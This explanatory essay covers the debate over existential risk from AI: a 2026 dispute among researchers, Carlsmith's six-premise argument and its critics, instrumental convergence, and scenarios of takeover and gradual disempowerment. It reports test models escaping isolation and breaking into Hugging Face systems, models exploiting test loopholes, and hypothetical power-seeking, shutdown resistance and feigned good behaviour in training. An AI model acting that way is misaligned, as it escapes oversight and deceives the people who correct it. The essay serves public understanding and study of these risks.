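# Whether advanced AI could threaten human survival, and how to act before anyone knows when

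## What the question is and the terms it needs

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems more capable than people will kill everyone or permanently deprive humanity of control over its future. Some researchers think this could happen within a few years. Others think the argument for it is weak, or that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability. The disagreement made national headlines in September 2026, when a researcher who had just left Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, and a senior colleague who stayed there spoke publicly about their fears.

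### The dispute of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years of training models there and at its rival OpenAI. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), backed him the next day. Hubinger wrote that he personally thought the chance of AI killing all humans was ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning systems far more capable than people, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

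The figure is Hubinger's own, not an official Anthropic estimate, as the Financial Express noted in *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). He also called the risk from current models low. He worries instead about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, so that progress speeds up, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* (2026). Coxon expects trouble sooner. He told the Wall Street Journal that "things could be out of control already" by the end of 2027, a remark repeated in Entrepreneur's *The Anthropic Researcher Who Quit Over AI Fears Isn't the Only One* (2026).

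Prominent researchers supported them. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it" but that an estimate of 10% was not unreasonable (IBTimes Australia, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). Paul Christiano, a long-standing writer on AI safety, saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

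The critics had different complaints. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suggested that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" from two companies about to sell shares to the public. That suspicion fits the companies better than it fits Coxon, who had just left, or Hinton, who resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, objected to the framing. In a passage that Prospect magazine quotes, he argues that regulation built around "a future fantasy" would draw attention away from the power technology companies already hold.

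In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped an isolated environment and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Coxon named that break-in as one of his reasons for speaking out. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits declined to predict the future, but he told Peter Hall, for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026), that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents and that better security practice might be the more attainable place to start.

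The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticized estimates of p(doom), the informal name for a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. That autumn they reposted an essay from two years earlier, *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, in which they argue that such probabilities can be "nothing more than guesses" and that no validated method supports them.

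### Whether, when, and what to do meanwhile

These people were answering three different questions: whether advanced AI could end humanity or permanently cripple it, when systems able to do so might exist, and what anyone should do while the first two questions are unsettled.

Hubinger's figure merges the danger with the date. Suppose, for simplicity, that only an AI system above some level of ability could kill everyone. Then:

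P(extinction by 2036) = P(such a system by 2036) × P(extinction by 2036, given such a system by then)

Suppose one person is certain that the machines will arrive within the decade and puts the chance that they would be fatal at 10%. Another puts the chance of arrival at 12.5% and the chance that they would be fatal at 80%. Multiplying each pair gives the same p(doom) for the decade, 10%, but the two people might act differently. The first might put everything into safety work that can be ready in ten years, while the second might use the time to keep anyone from building such a machine at all. Deciding whether a given measure is wise also requires knowing what it costs and whether it works.

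People can decide what to do before they answer the other questions. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had long worried more about climate change than about AI, but he agreed to advise a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he explains that he agreed because the stakes are high and he does not know how worried he ought to be. He calls himself "far too uncertain" to argue for any position on the danger itself.

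### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be among the worst events in history, but it would not meet this definition if the survivors could rebuild. A world in which billions of people live under machines they can never remove would meet it. Hubinger's phrase "kill all humans" therefore covers only extinction. His colleague Samuel Marks used a wider phrase, "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which a person could consistently consider much more likely.

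Superintelligence means an AI system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it would also have to outdo the leading specialists in drug design, programming, negotiation, military planning and most other mental work. An AI system could become dangerous before it reached that level. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in an essay quoted by CBS News that to become very useful or very dangerous, a system need not match every human capability and "just needs to surpass enough of them".

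Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Going to the spot and going for the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, so the training could not distinguish between the two goals. Misalignment can also arise when the stated goal is a poor stand-in for the real one. In another experiment in the report, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. Neither case involves malice or comes close to a catastrophe, and showing that misalignment could threaten human survival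 takes a good deal of further argument.

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, best given as a probability distribution. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2070 that AI can do all the work of a software company. The middle date attracts the most attention, but a cautious planner may care more about the 10% chance of arrival by 2028. Coxon's remark about the end of 2027 includes a date but only a "could" in place of a probability. Bengio and colleagues are no more definite about the period to 2030, as they find it plausible that progress slows or levels off, continues at its current rate, or accelerates dramatically.

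### Where the worry comes from

The idea is about as old as the study of AI. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, wrote in 1951 that once machines could think and converse with one another, people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity would also design machines better than they could, so it could build a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Such ideas were speculation for decades. Martin Rees compared belief in a coming machine takeoff to belief in the Rapture, and Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, calls this early scepticism "perfectly reasonable". From about 2000 researchers began to reason more formally, treating an AI system as an agent that maximises expected value.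 The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this work together in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his best-known thought experiment, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips converts the Earth into a paperclip factory and stops its overseers from interfering, because interference would mean fewer paperclips. Burden points out that humans do not obviously maximise anything, and that it is unclear whether a superintelligence would. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the reduction of extinction risk from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement gave no probability, date or policy, which may help explain why so many people could agree to it.

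### Known odds, unknown odds and no agreed model

Not knowing whether AI will end humanity differs from not knowing how a die will land. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) explains how decision theorists distinguish between risk, ambiguity and uncertainty. A player rolling a fair die faces risk, because they know every possible outcome, its consequences and its probability. With a loaded die, the player faces ambiguity, because they don't know the chance of a six but could estimate it by rolling the die repeatedly. After 600 rolls, the share of sixes would normally be within about three percentage points of the true chance. Under uncertainty in the strict sense, the player can't list the possible outcomes or their consequences, and couldn't learn them from any available number of rolls.

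People who must act in that last condition often face deep uncertainty, a situation in which informed people cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. For example, three geologists might disagree about a cracked hillside above a village. The first thinks heavy rain will bring the slope down, the second thinks only an earthquake could, and the third thinks it stopped moving centuries ago. Better rainfall records would sharpen the first geologist's estimate but would mean little to the other two.

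Narayanan and Kapoor place AI extinction at the far end of a similar scale, where past cases offer the least guidance. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Car insurers compare a new driver with a set of past cases, called a reference class. Their estimates might shift by 20% depending on which drivers they include, which is good enough for their business. The right reference class is less clear for a political event such as a Greek exit from the euro, which analysts could compare to failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency changes. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. A good theory can make up for a thin record, as physics does for asteroid impacts,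 but no comparable theory exists for AI, so forecasters have only personal judgement to rely on.

Their argument is a strong reason not to treat Hubinger's 10% as a measurement. It gives no reason to think the danger is small, since a confident 0.1% would need the same missing support. They conclude that a government must explain why it restricts what people may do if the restriction is to be legitimate, and that a number without a method behind it is not an explanation. Hinton's two remarks to the BBC are compatible with much of this. One can leave his 10% out of a policy calculation and still take it as a sign that a well-informed person is alarmed.

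Averages can hide disagreement among experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study, surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method (repeated rounds of structured questioning). Their median scores for expected harm clustered around "substantial", but they disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes.

The break-ins of 2026 show how a dispute about the model differs from one about a number. Coxon and Hubinger see early signs of a catastrophe in the same events that Dinaburg treats as a computer security problem. More break-ins of the same kind would not obviously settle the dispute, because they would fit both readings. Hall reports that Anthropic's own reading changed within two months. In July it described three intrusions by its models during tests as failures of operations more than of alignment. In September, after finding another, it put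 more weight on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the practical problem the "evidence dilemma", in a report that drew on more than 100 experts and on nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that turn out to be ineffective or even harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The dilemma is sharp for what they call loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, a risk whose "likelihood, nature, and timing remain uncertain". They judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for it, but they relied on evidence published before December 2025, well before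 the Hugging Face break-in.

Waiting will not reliably produce proof of whether advanced AI is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes uncertainty about advanced AI as largely epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge rather than chance. Developers can explain very little of why a model made one decision over another, and its behavior in a laboratory does not guarantee its behavior elsewhere. Observation can reduce this kind of uncertainty, as when repeated rolls reveal that a die is loaded, but with AI it is likely to last as long as developers build systems the way they do now.

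Acting early also has downsides, and particular people bear them. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a government that restricts the open release of AI models. It would be asking the companies and individuals who benefit from open models to give them up because of a speculative future harm. Stilgoe worries that acting early would take effort away from governing the technology already in use.

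Gowers remarks that if mathematicians lowered the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million, a thousandth of the world's population. The arithmetic is right, but nobody has measured the 0.1%, and nobody at present knows how to. There is still a case for some precaution, because a government can repeal a needless rule, though with some loss and perhaps with difficulty, whereas after an extinction nobody would be left to correct the mistake. That does not show which precaution to take or how much to give up for it.

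Three things bear on whether AI could end humanity: Carlsmith's six-step argument that AI could disempower humanity, the record of earlier waves of automation, and the forecasting tournament on human extinction. Two bear on when: the trend measured by the research organisation METR and the dated forecast AI 2027. Four bear on what to do in the meantime: the precautions at Los Alamos and Asilomar, the economics of acting before the date is known, what became of developers' safety commitments, and the 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI development.

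## Carlsmith's six-step argument that AI could disempower humanity

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first made public in April 2021, Joseph Carlsmith splits the danger into six premises and gives each one a probability. Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, was trying to show how he reached his estimate, which most people who put a number on AI catastrophe do not do. Readers who disagree with him can substitute their own probability for any premise and see how the overall estimate changes.

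### The premises and their product

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The models they use to plan also represent, with reasonable accuracy, what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A chess program plans, but it doesn't qualify because it models only the board, not its owner or its off switch.

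Carlsmith estimates the probability of six things happening by 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. He puts the chance that APS systems become possible and affordable at 65%, drawing on Open Philanthropy research and expert opinion. He puts the chance of strong incentives to build them at 80%, because planning and understanding the world seem useful for much of the work people want done. Most of the remaining 20% is for the possibility that collections of specialised programs do that work instead.

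The next premise, about alignment, is that systems that avoid unintended power-seeking in the situations they actually encounter will be much harder to build than systems that fail at this but still look attractive to use. This is a lower bar for alignment than good behavior in every physically possible situation, which Carlsmith expects to be very difficult to achieve. He gives the premise a 40% probability. He expects ordinary testing to catch many problems in advance, and regulation, liability and the threat of personal harm to discourage people from deploying doubtful systems.

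If alignment proves that hard, he gives a 65% chance that deployed systems will seek power on a scale that causes more than a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Smaller accidents might prompt people to fix the problem before then. If the damage does reach that scale, he gives a 40% chance that the power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, and a 95% chance that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who expected the machines to build a valuable civilisation of their own might dispute the 95%.

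| By 2070, given the rows above | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far | Total if this row were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| Some seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
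| This grows into the disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The product of the six probabilities is about 5%. Certainty that alignment is hard would raise it only to about 13%, with the other premises unchanged. Lowering a single premise far enough, however, can bring the total close to zero. If the chance that a trillion-dollar disaster grows into the disempowerment of humanity were 5% instead of 40%, the total would drop to 0.6%. A high total requires high confidence in every premise. With 90% on each, the total is 53%.

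In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He did not give new figures for the separate premises, but raising the probability that alignment is difficult from 40% to 80% would have been enough. He always treated the numbers as rough. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

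### Why power would help with almost any goal

Power-seeking means gaining resources, influence or protection from shutdown because these help with almost any goal. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only one during certain storms. That could do a lot of harm without threatening humanity's future. The system would be much more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted the engineers who came to remove it. It could do both without caring about power for its own sake, because more computers and continued operation would help it pursue the objectives it already had.

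Agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, an idea researchers call instrumental convergence. Bostrom's list of such means includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the point about survival with a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off.

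Simple AI systems have already learned to use and control resources. OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, but rewarded neither team for touching the objects. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. The seekers learned to climb over with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp and lock it away before the seekers could reach it. Carlsmith notes that the environment was very simple and that nobody was trying to discourage the behavior.

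There is also a mathematical version of this argument. Suppose that a machine can end up in any of ten final situations, that shutdown leads to only one of them, and that exactly one of the ten is best for the machine's goal. If nobody knows anything else about the goal, there is a nine in ten chance that the machine does better by staying on. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general theorems in 2021 about the value of keeping options open. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that such theorems do not establish power-seeking extreme enough to threaten humanity. One difficulty is that the example treats every goal as equally likely, but developers do not pick goals at random. Counting possible goals is therefore a poor guide to the ones developers will produce.

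Carlsmith regards instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could be false. Training might give a system habits of thought that steer it away from plans involving power, even while it pursues a bad objective. But this strikes him as "a delicate dance", because the system would have to understand that power would help it and consistently disregard that fact.

### Why good behavior in training may leave the wrong goal

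A developer could avoid this by giving the system goals that make harmful power-seeking unattractive, but developers do not write goals directly into most modern AI systems. They adjust a system until it behaves well by some measure, and that measure may poorly reflect what they want. One AI system, rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course, learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks again and again. Another, which learned a grasping task from human feedback, moved its hand so that it appeared to be holding the object when it wasn't.

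Mistakes like these are usually easy to fix in weak systems. They get harder to fix as systems become more capable, because people cannot check everything a very capable system does. If people reward work that looks good to them, they may also reward the system for hiding its faults.

Even a perfect measure would not remove the problem, because different goals can produce the same score, as in the coin experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that learns to leave mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. It might learn to look for green arrows instead of the exit, and then it might miss the exit in a maze where the arrow is somewhere else.

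In a more elaborate example, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans ended up wanting things that used to go along with that, such as sex and status, and many use birth control. In a computer simulation of evolution by David Ackley and Michael Littman, trees hid the agents from predators. The agents evolved such a strong attraction to trees that, once past reproductive age, they stayed there until they starved.

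A strategically aware system might perform well in training, whatever its long-term goals, because it understands that good results would lead to its release and give it more influence. Carlsmith says that how often such problems would occur is an open empirical question. Developers may learn to search for inputs that expose bad goals, or to read a system's goals from its internal workings.

### The reviewers' estimates

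Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review the draft. Carlsmith published twelve of the responses, with a table of their probabilities, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). The overall estimates for 2070 ranged from 0.00002%, or about one in five million, to more than 77%. Thorstad gave the lowest, and the highest came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. Between them were Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, at 0.4%; the philosopher David Wallace at 2%; Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, at 9%; and the forecaster Eli Lifland at 30%. The median lies between 2% and 3.5%, but it doesn't represent the views of any wider group, because the readers were invited and several already worked on AI risk.

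The reviewers disagreed most about whether alignment is hard and whether people could contain a disaster. Thorstad put the probability of alignment difficulty at 0.1%, while Soares put a similar premise at 95%. Leopold Aschenbrenner put the probability of disempowerment at 20%, because he thought rival powers, good computer security and control over computing hardware should make correction fairly easy. Daniel Kokotajlo put it at 95%, because he doubted that civilisation would respond adequately and saw many ways useful warnings might never come.

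In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting shorter-term events. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, compares their answers with his own. They were more worried than he was about the early steps, with medians of 80% for feasibility, 90% for incentives and 58% for alignment difficulty. They were less worried about the later steps, because they expected people to cope even though AI would probably be hard to align. They gave 25% to a trillion-dollar failure, 5% to that failure growing into the disempowerment of humanity and 40% to this being an existential catastrophe. Their overall estimate was 1%.

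Carlsmith moved his estimates only slightly towards the forecasters'. He did not find their written arguments persuasive, and he was unsure how far a good record on shorter-term questions carries over to forecasts about 2070. He also considered the final premise largely a matter of ethics, on which he saw less reason to defer to forecasters. These reasons are fair, but they don't make his 40% estimate for disempowerment any better supported than their 5%.

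### How much power would a machine want?

Thorstad's main objection is that people start from the modest claim that power is useful for many goals and infer the extreme claim that AI systems would disempower humanity to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent can likewise find power useful without pursuing it by every available means, and one that does pursue power may stop far short of world domination, as nearly every ambitious human does. To threaten humanity's survival, AI systems would have to value power so much, or people so little, that they found permanently disempowering humanity acceptable.

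Ordinary misalignment would not be enough for the argument. Thorstad imagines a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. Its goals would not be quite what anyone wanted, but it would not threaten civilisation. He asks why errors in training should produce something so much worse. Russell once imagined a superintelligence that, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives every living person tumours to run medical trials. When Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused and explained that the purpose of a cure is to save lives and reduce suffering. He also thinks that errors of the green-arrow kind become rarer as training covers more situations, and that no known example is nearly as extreme as the argument requires.

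The GPT-4o exchange is evidence against one old version of the worry, in which a highly intelligent machine follows orders too literally. But Carlsmith had always expected advanced systems to understand what people want. His concern is whether they would pursue it for its own sake. An AI system could be trained with bananas as its reward, in an environment where it must understand humans to get them. It might learn to describe good behavior perfectly, and to behave that way as long as it got bananas, but still care only about bananas. Thorstad would have received the same answer from a system with good values and from one pretending to have them.

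Carlsmith also does not think that human moderation proves much about AI. Most people do not try to start a billion-dollar company, because it takes great effort and is unlikely to succeed, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People are also restrained by laws, by moral scruples and by living among others of roughly equal ability. A machine much more capable than everyone around it might face weaker constraints, and the two philosophers disagree about whether it would have moral scruples.

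Thorstad shows that nobody has proved the extreme claim. This is a serious problem for anyone who is nearly certain of catastrophe, but less so for Carlsmith, who gave only a 40% chance that alignment would be as difficult as his argument requires. To support his own figure of 0.1%, Thorstad also needs a positive reason to expect that practically any system attractive enough to release would be safe. Polite answers from a chatbot are weak evidence for that.

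In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring with it a drive to dominate. Humans have that drive because they evolved as social primates that competed for rank and mates, and machines did not. This is a good answer to people who assume that intelligent machines will be ambitious like humans, but it misses Carlsmith's argument, in which a machine seeks power as a means and needs no instinct for it, as with Russell's coffee robot. LeCun made a better reply in an online debate with Russell and others, where he said that designers would have to be foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. Carlsmith takes this seriously. Developers, unlike evolution, can deliberately train machines to avoid seeking power, and this may prove easy.

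### Does the argument need an intelligence explosion?

Thorstad doubts that AI will undergo a rapid burst of recursive self-improvement, which people often assume it would need before it could overpower humanity. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), he argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures, that large increases in computing power have tended to produce much smaller gains in performance, and that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. For example, a system that could design chips a hundred times faster would still have to wait for someone to build the factory.

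Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that Thorstad's may be among the strongest arguments against an intelligence explosion. They still consider such an explosion a real possibility, and they think the AI engineering that AI coding agents now do may be an early stage of it.

None of Carlsmith's premises requires an intelligence explosion. An explosion would mainly affect whether people can correct their mistakes. If AI abilities rise gradually, people may see systems steal money or seize infrastructure while the damage can still be contained. Companies could then recall products, and governments could pass laws or sign treaties. Carlsmith points out that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and that people have largely refrained from human cloning for ethical reasons.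 A sudden jump in ability would leave less time for any of this. Readers persuaded by Thorstad should therefore lower their probability of disempowerment, but not to zero. Rival companies might keep using unsafe systems because the safe ones cost more or do less, and a system might behave well until it had a good chance of taking power.

AI systems could also be dangerous in large numbers, even if none of them were superintelligent. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes a future in which millions of AI systems of roughly human ability control large parts of the economy and many weapons systems. Conflict with them could be disastrous.

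### Does multiplying six steps bias the answer?

Soares called the report clear and well reasoned in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, but he thought 5% was much too low. He objected partly to the method, because people hesitate to assign very high probabilities, so each extra premise tends to lower the product. A commenter in the online discussion of the reviews gave an extreme example in which someone adds ten practically certain conditions, such as the universe not having destroyed itself in the meantime. If that person, out of modesty, gave each condition only a 99% probability, the ten together would reduce the estimate by about a tenth for no good reason.

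Soares would also reverse the argument's structure. Carlsmith lists six things that must all go wrong for catastrophe to occur, whereas Soares thinks many things must all go right for humanity to survive. Rob Bensinger, commenting on Carlsmith's draft, made the related point that a 5% chance of catastrophe implies about 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which struck him as an awful lot of confidence.

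Carlsmith accepts that the bias is possible. People may fail to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true, and so treat linked events as independent. The conclusion could also be true even if some premises are false, so the product of his probabilities is strictly a lower bound. But he told critics of the draft that not breaking a claim into premises can hide how many things it requires. Someone who asks only whether AI will destroy us, for example, may never notice that a yes depends on people failing to contain the damage.

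Carlsmith also tried a shorter version with three premises, giving 65% to feasibility, 35% to alignment difficulty and 20% to disempowerment on a catastrophic scale. The product was again about 5%. This agreement is only weak support for the estimate, because he had already worked through the long version and chose the new numbers to be consistent with it.

The forecasts are a somewhat better test. Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives about 0.2%, whereas their direct estimate was 1%. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The direct estimate was higher in both cases, as Soares would predict. The gaps might have other causes, though. A product of medians need not match the median of people's individual products, and a direct estimate can include routes to catastrophe that the six premises leave out. At most, the gaps show that Carlsmith's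 method may understate his own considered view, perhaps by a factor of a few. An error of that size cannot explain most of the difference between Soares and Thorstad, who disagree about the facts.

### The case for near-certainty

Soares later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of his institute. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, every human will die. They do not claim to know when this will happen. Because their claim is conditional, it does not address whether building a superintelligence is feasible.

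Yudkowsky and Soares start from how developers make AI. Engineers run a process that adjusts an enormous quantity of numbers until a large model performs well, rather than designing it piece by piece, and nobody can read from those numbers what goals the model will have. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those goals to be strange. Evolution favored human ancestors who ate energy-rich food, yet their descendants invented sweeteners with almost no energy. A superintelligence might have equally odd goals, and hardly any of them would be best satisfied by a world full of happy, free humans. It would have uses for the energy and materials that people need to live, and could take them without hating anyone.

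They add that developers will get only one real attempt. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody might survive the first failure to align a machine capable of killing everyone. Methods that had worked on weaker systems would have to work the first time on a machine that could see through and defeat them.

Under Carlsmith's argument, near-certainty that AI will disempower humanity requires very high confidence in every premise. If the machines are assumed to be feasible and each of his other five premises gets 95%, the result is 77%. Near-certainty requires about 99% on each, unless the steps are hardly separate at all. Yudkowsky and Soares hold something like this second view. They think a vastly superior mind with alien goals would make all the later steps follow almost automatically.

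The point about having one attempt is the strongest part of their case, because it doesn't depend on an exact theory of what machines will want. Their confidence about goals is harder to justify. Developers can test a system, retrain it and try to examine its internals, whereas evolution had no check on whether organisms had picked up the intended goal and no way to correct them when they hadn't. Developers may do this badly, but a method can be unreliable without being almost certain to fail. People may also learn a good deal about stronger systems from weaker ones, especially if progress is gradual.

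Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity can survive by not building superintelligence, and they conclude that governments should make an international agreement to stop anyone from building it.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues ask how humanity could survive AI and find four main ways. Scientific barriers could prevent AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. Humanity could ban the research that would make AI that powerful. Powerful AI systems could have goals that keep them from destroying humanity. Or people could reliably detect and disable systems whose goals would lead them to destroy it.

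Each route has a weak point. Recent progress, and the talent and money behind it, make a permanent scientific barrier doubtful. A ban would need worldwide agreement, but every country and company would benefit from breaking it. Friendly goals are doubtful because machines might compete with humans for scarce resources, and may resent or resist human plans to control them. Detection relies on safety measures that have limits, yet more powerful systems need more reliable ones. The three philosophers mostly consider periods of a few thousand years, over which small risks accumulate. If a fatal failure had a 0.1% chance of occurring each year, the chance of at least one in a thousand years would be about 63%.

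They compare the routes to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but humanity survives if any slice stops the danger. To estimate the overall risk, multiply the chances that each slice fails given that the earlier ones have failed. Four slices that each fail half the time leave a risk of about 6%, and four that each fail one time in five leave 0.16%. The philosophers argue that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence in the survival routes to rule out a significant risk.

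The numbers depend heavily on how the failures are linked. For example, rivalry between the United States and China could both prevent a ban and rush the safety testing that detection depends on. Someone who judged each protection separately would then be too optimistic. The method is useful to sceptics too, because they have to say which protection they are counting on, but it doesn't provide the missing evidence. Cappelen and colleagues want to put the burden of proof on those who expect humanity to survive, and a sceptic can fairly reply that people who predict an unprecedented catastrophe bear one too.

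### Could AI actually kill everyone?

Carlsmith's fifth premise is that misaligned power-seeking grows into the disempowerment of humanity. He gave it 40%, and the superforecasters gave it 5%. Using their figure divides his total by eight, a larger reduction than any of their other answers produces. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, of the American research organisation RAND, studied the most extreme form of disempowerment, human extinction. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they tried to describe how AI might cause it through nuclear war, disease or deliberate changes to the climate. They began with the hypothesis that AI could not conclusively threaten humanity with extinction, because people are so numerous, widespread and adaptable.

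The researchers judged that even a full nuclear war would probably leave survivors. They could not rule out extinction by biological or climatic means, although either would be immensely difficult to bring about. An AI system would need to aim for extinction, gain control of important physical systems, and persuade or deceive people into helping it while concealing what it was doing. It would also have to keep itself running with no humans left to maintain the machinery. The researchers thought such an attempt would probably take long enough for people to notice and respond.

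This study examined what is possible, so it cannot show whether Carlsmith's 40% is too high, but it does make sudden or accidental extinction look much less plausible. It has less bearing on disempowerment, because an AI system seeking control could do without RAND's hardest requirements for extinction. A system that depended on human technicians would have good reason to keep them alive, perhaps for a very long time, and humanity could still have lost control of its future.

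Yudkowsky and Soares would reply to the RAND study that a superintelligence would find methods no RAND researcher could think of. That may be true, but nobody can test it, and the same reply could be made to any analysis that found extinction difficult.

### Losing control without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a slower route that doesn't require any AI system to plot against anyone. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they cannot work without people. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have practical reasons to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Those reasons weaken if AI does nearly all of this work more cheaply.

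Humans could lose control through a series of steps that each look sensible. A company that keeps human managers might lose business to one that does not. A government might let AI draft its laws because the drafts are better, until no official understands them well enough to object. People might spend more of their time with AI companions and with stories and music that AI produces, which would shift their opinions. These changes could also reinforce one another. Companies run by AI could use their wealth to influence laws, and the new laws could give those companies more freedom. Humans might keep the right to vote and own property but find that neither had much effect, and by then they might be unable to reverse the changes.

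The mechanism roughly resembles what happens in states that live on oil revenue, where a ruler who does not depend on taxes has less need to listen to the people who would otherwise pay them. But the outcome is not fixed, since Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them. Humans would begin with the votes, the property and the legal authority, and they could use their own AI advisers to defend them. Kulveit and colleagues need to explain why people who saw their influence slipping would not act in time. Their best answer is that competition would prevent it, because any company or country that held back alone would lose ground to its rivals.

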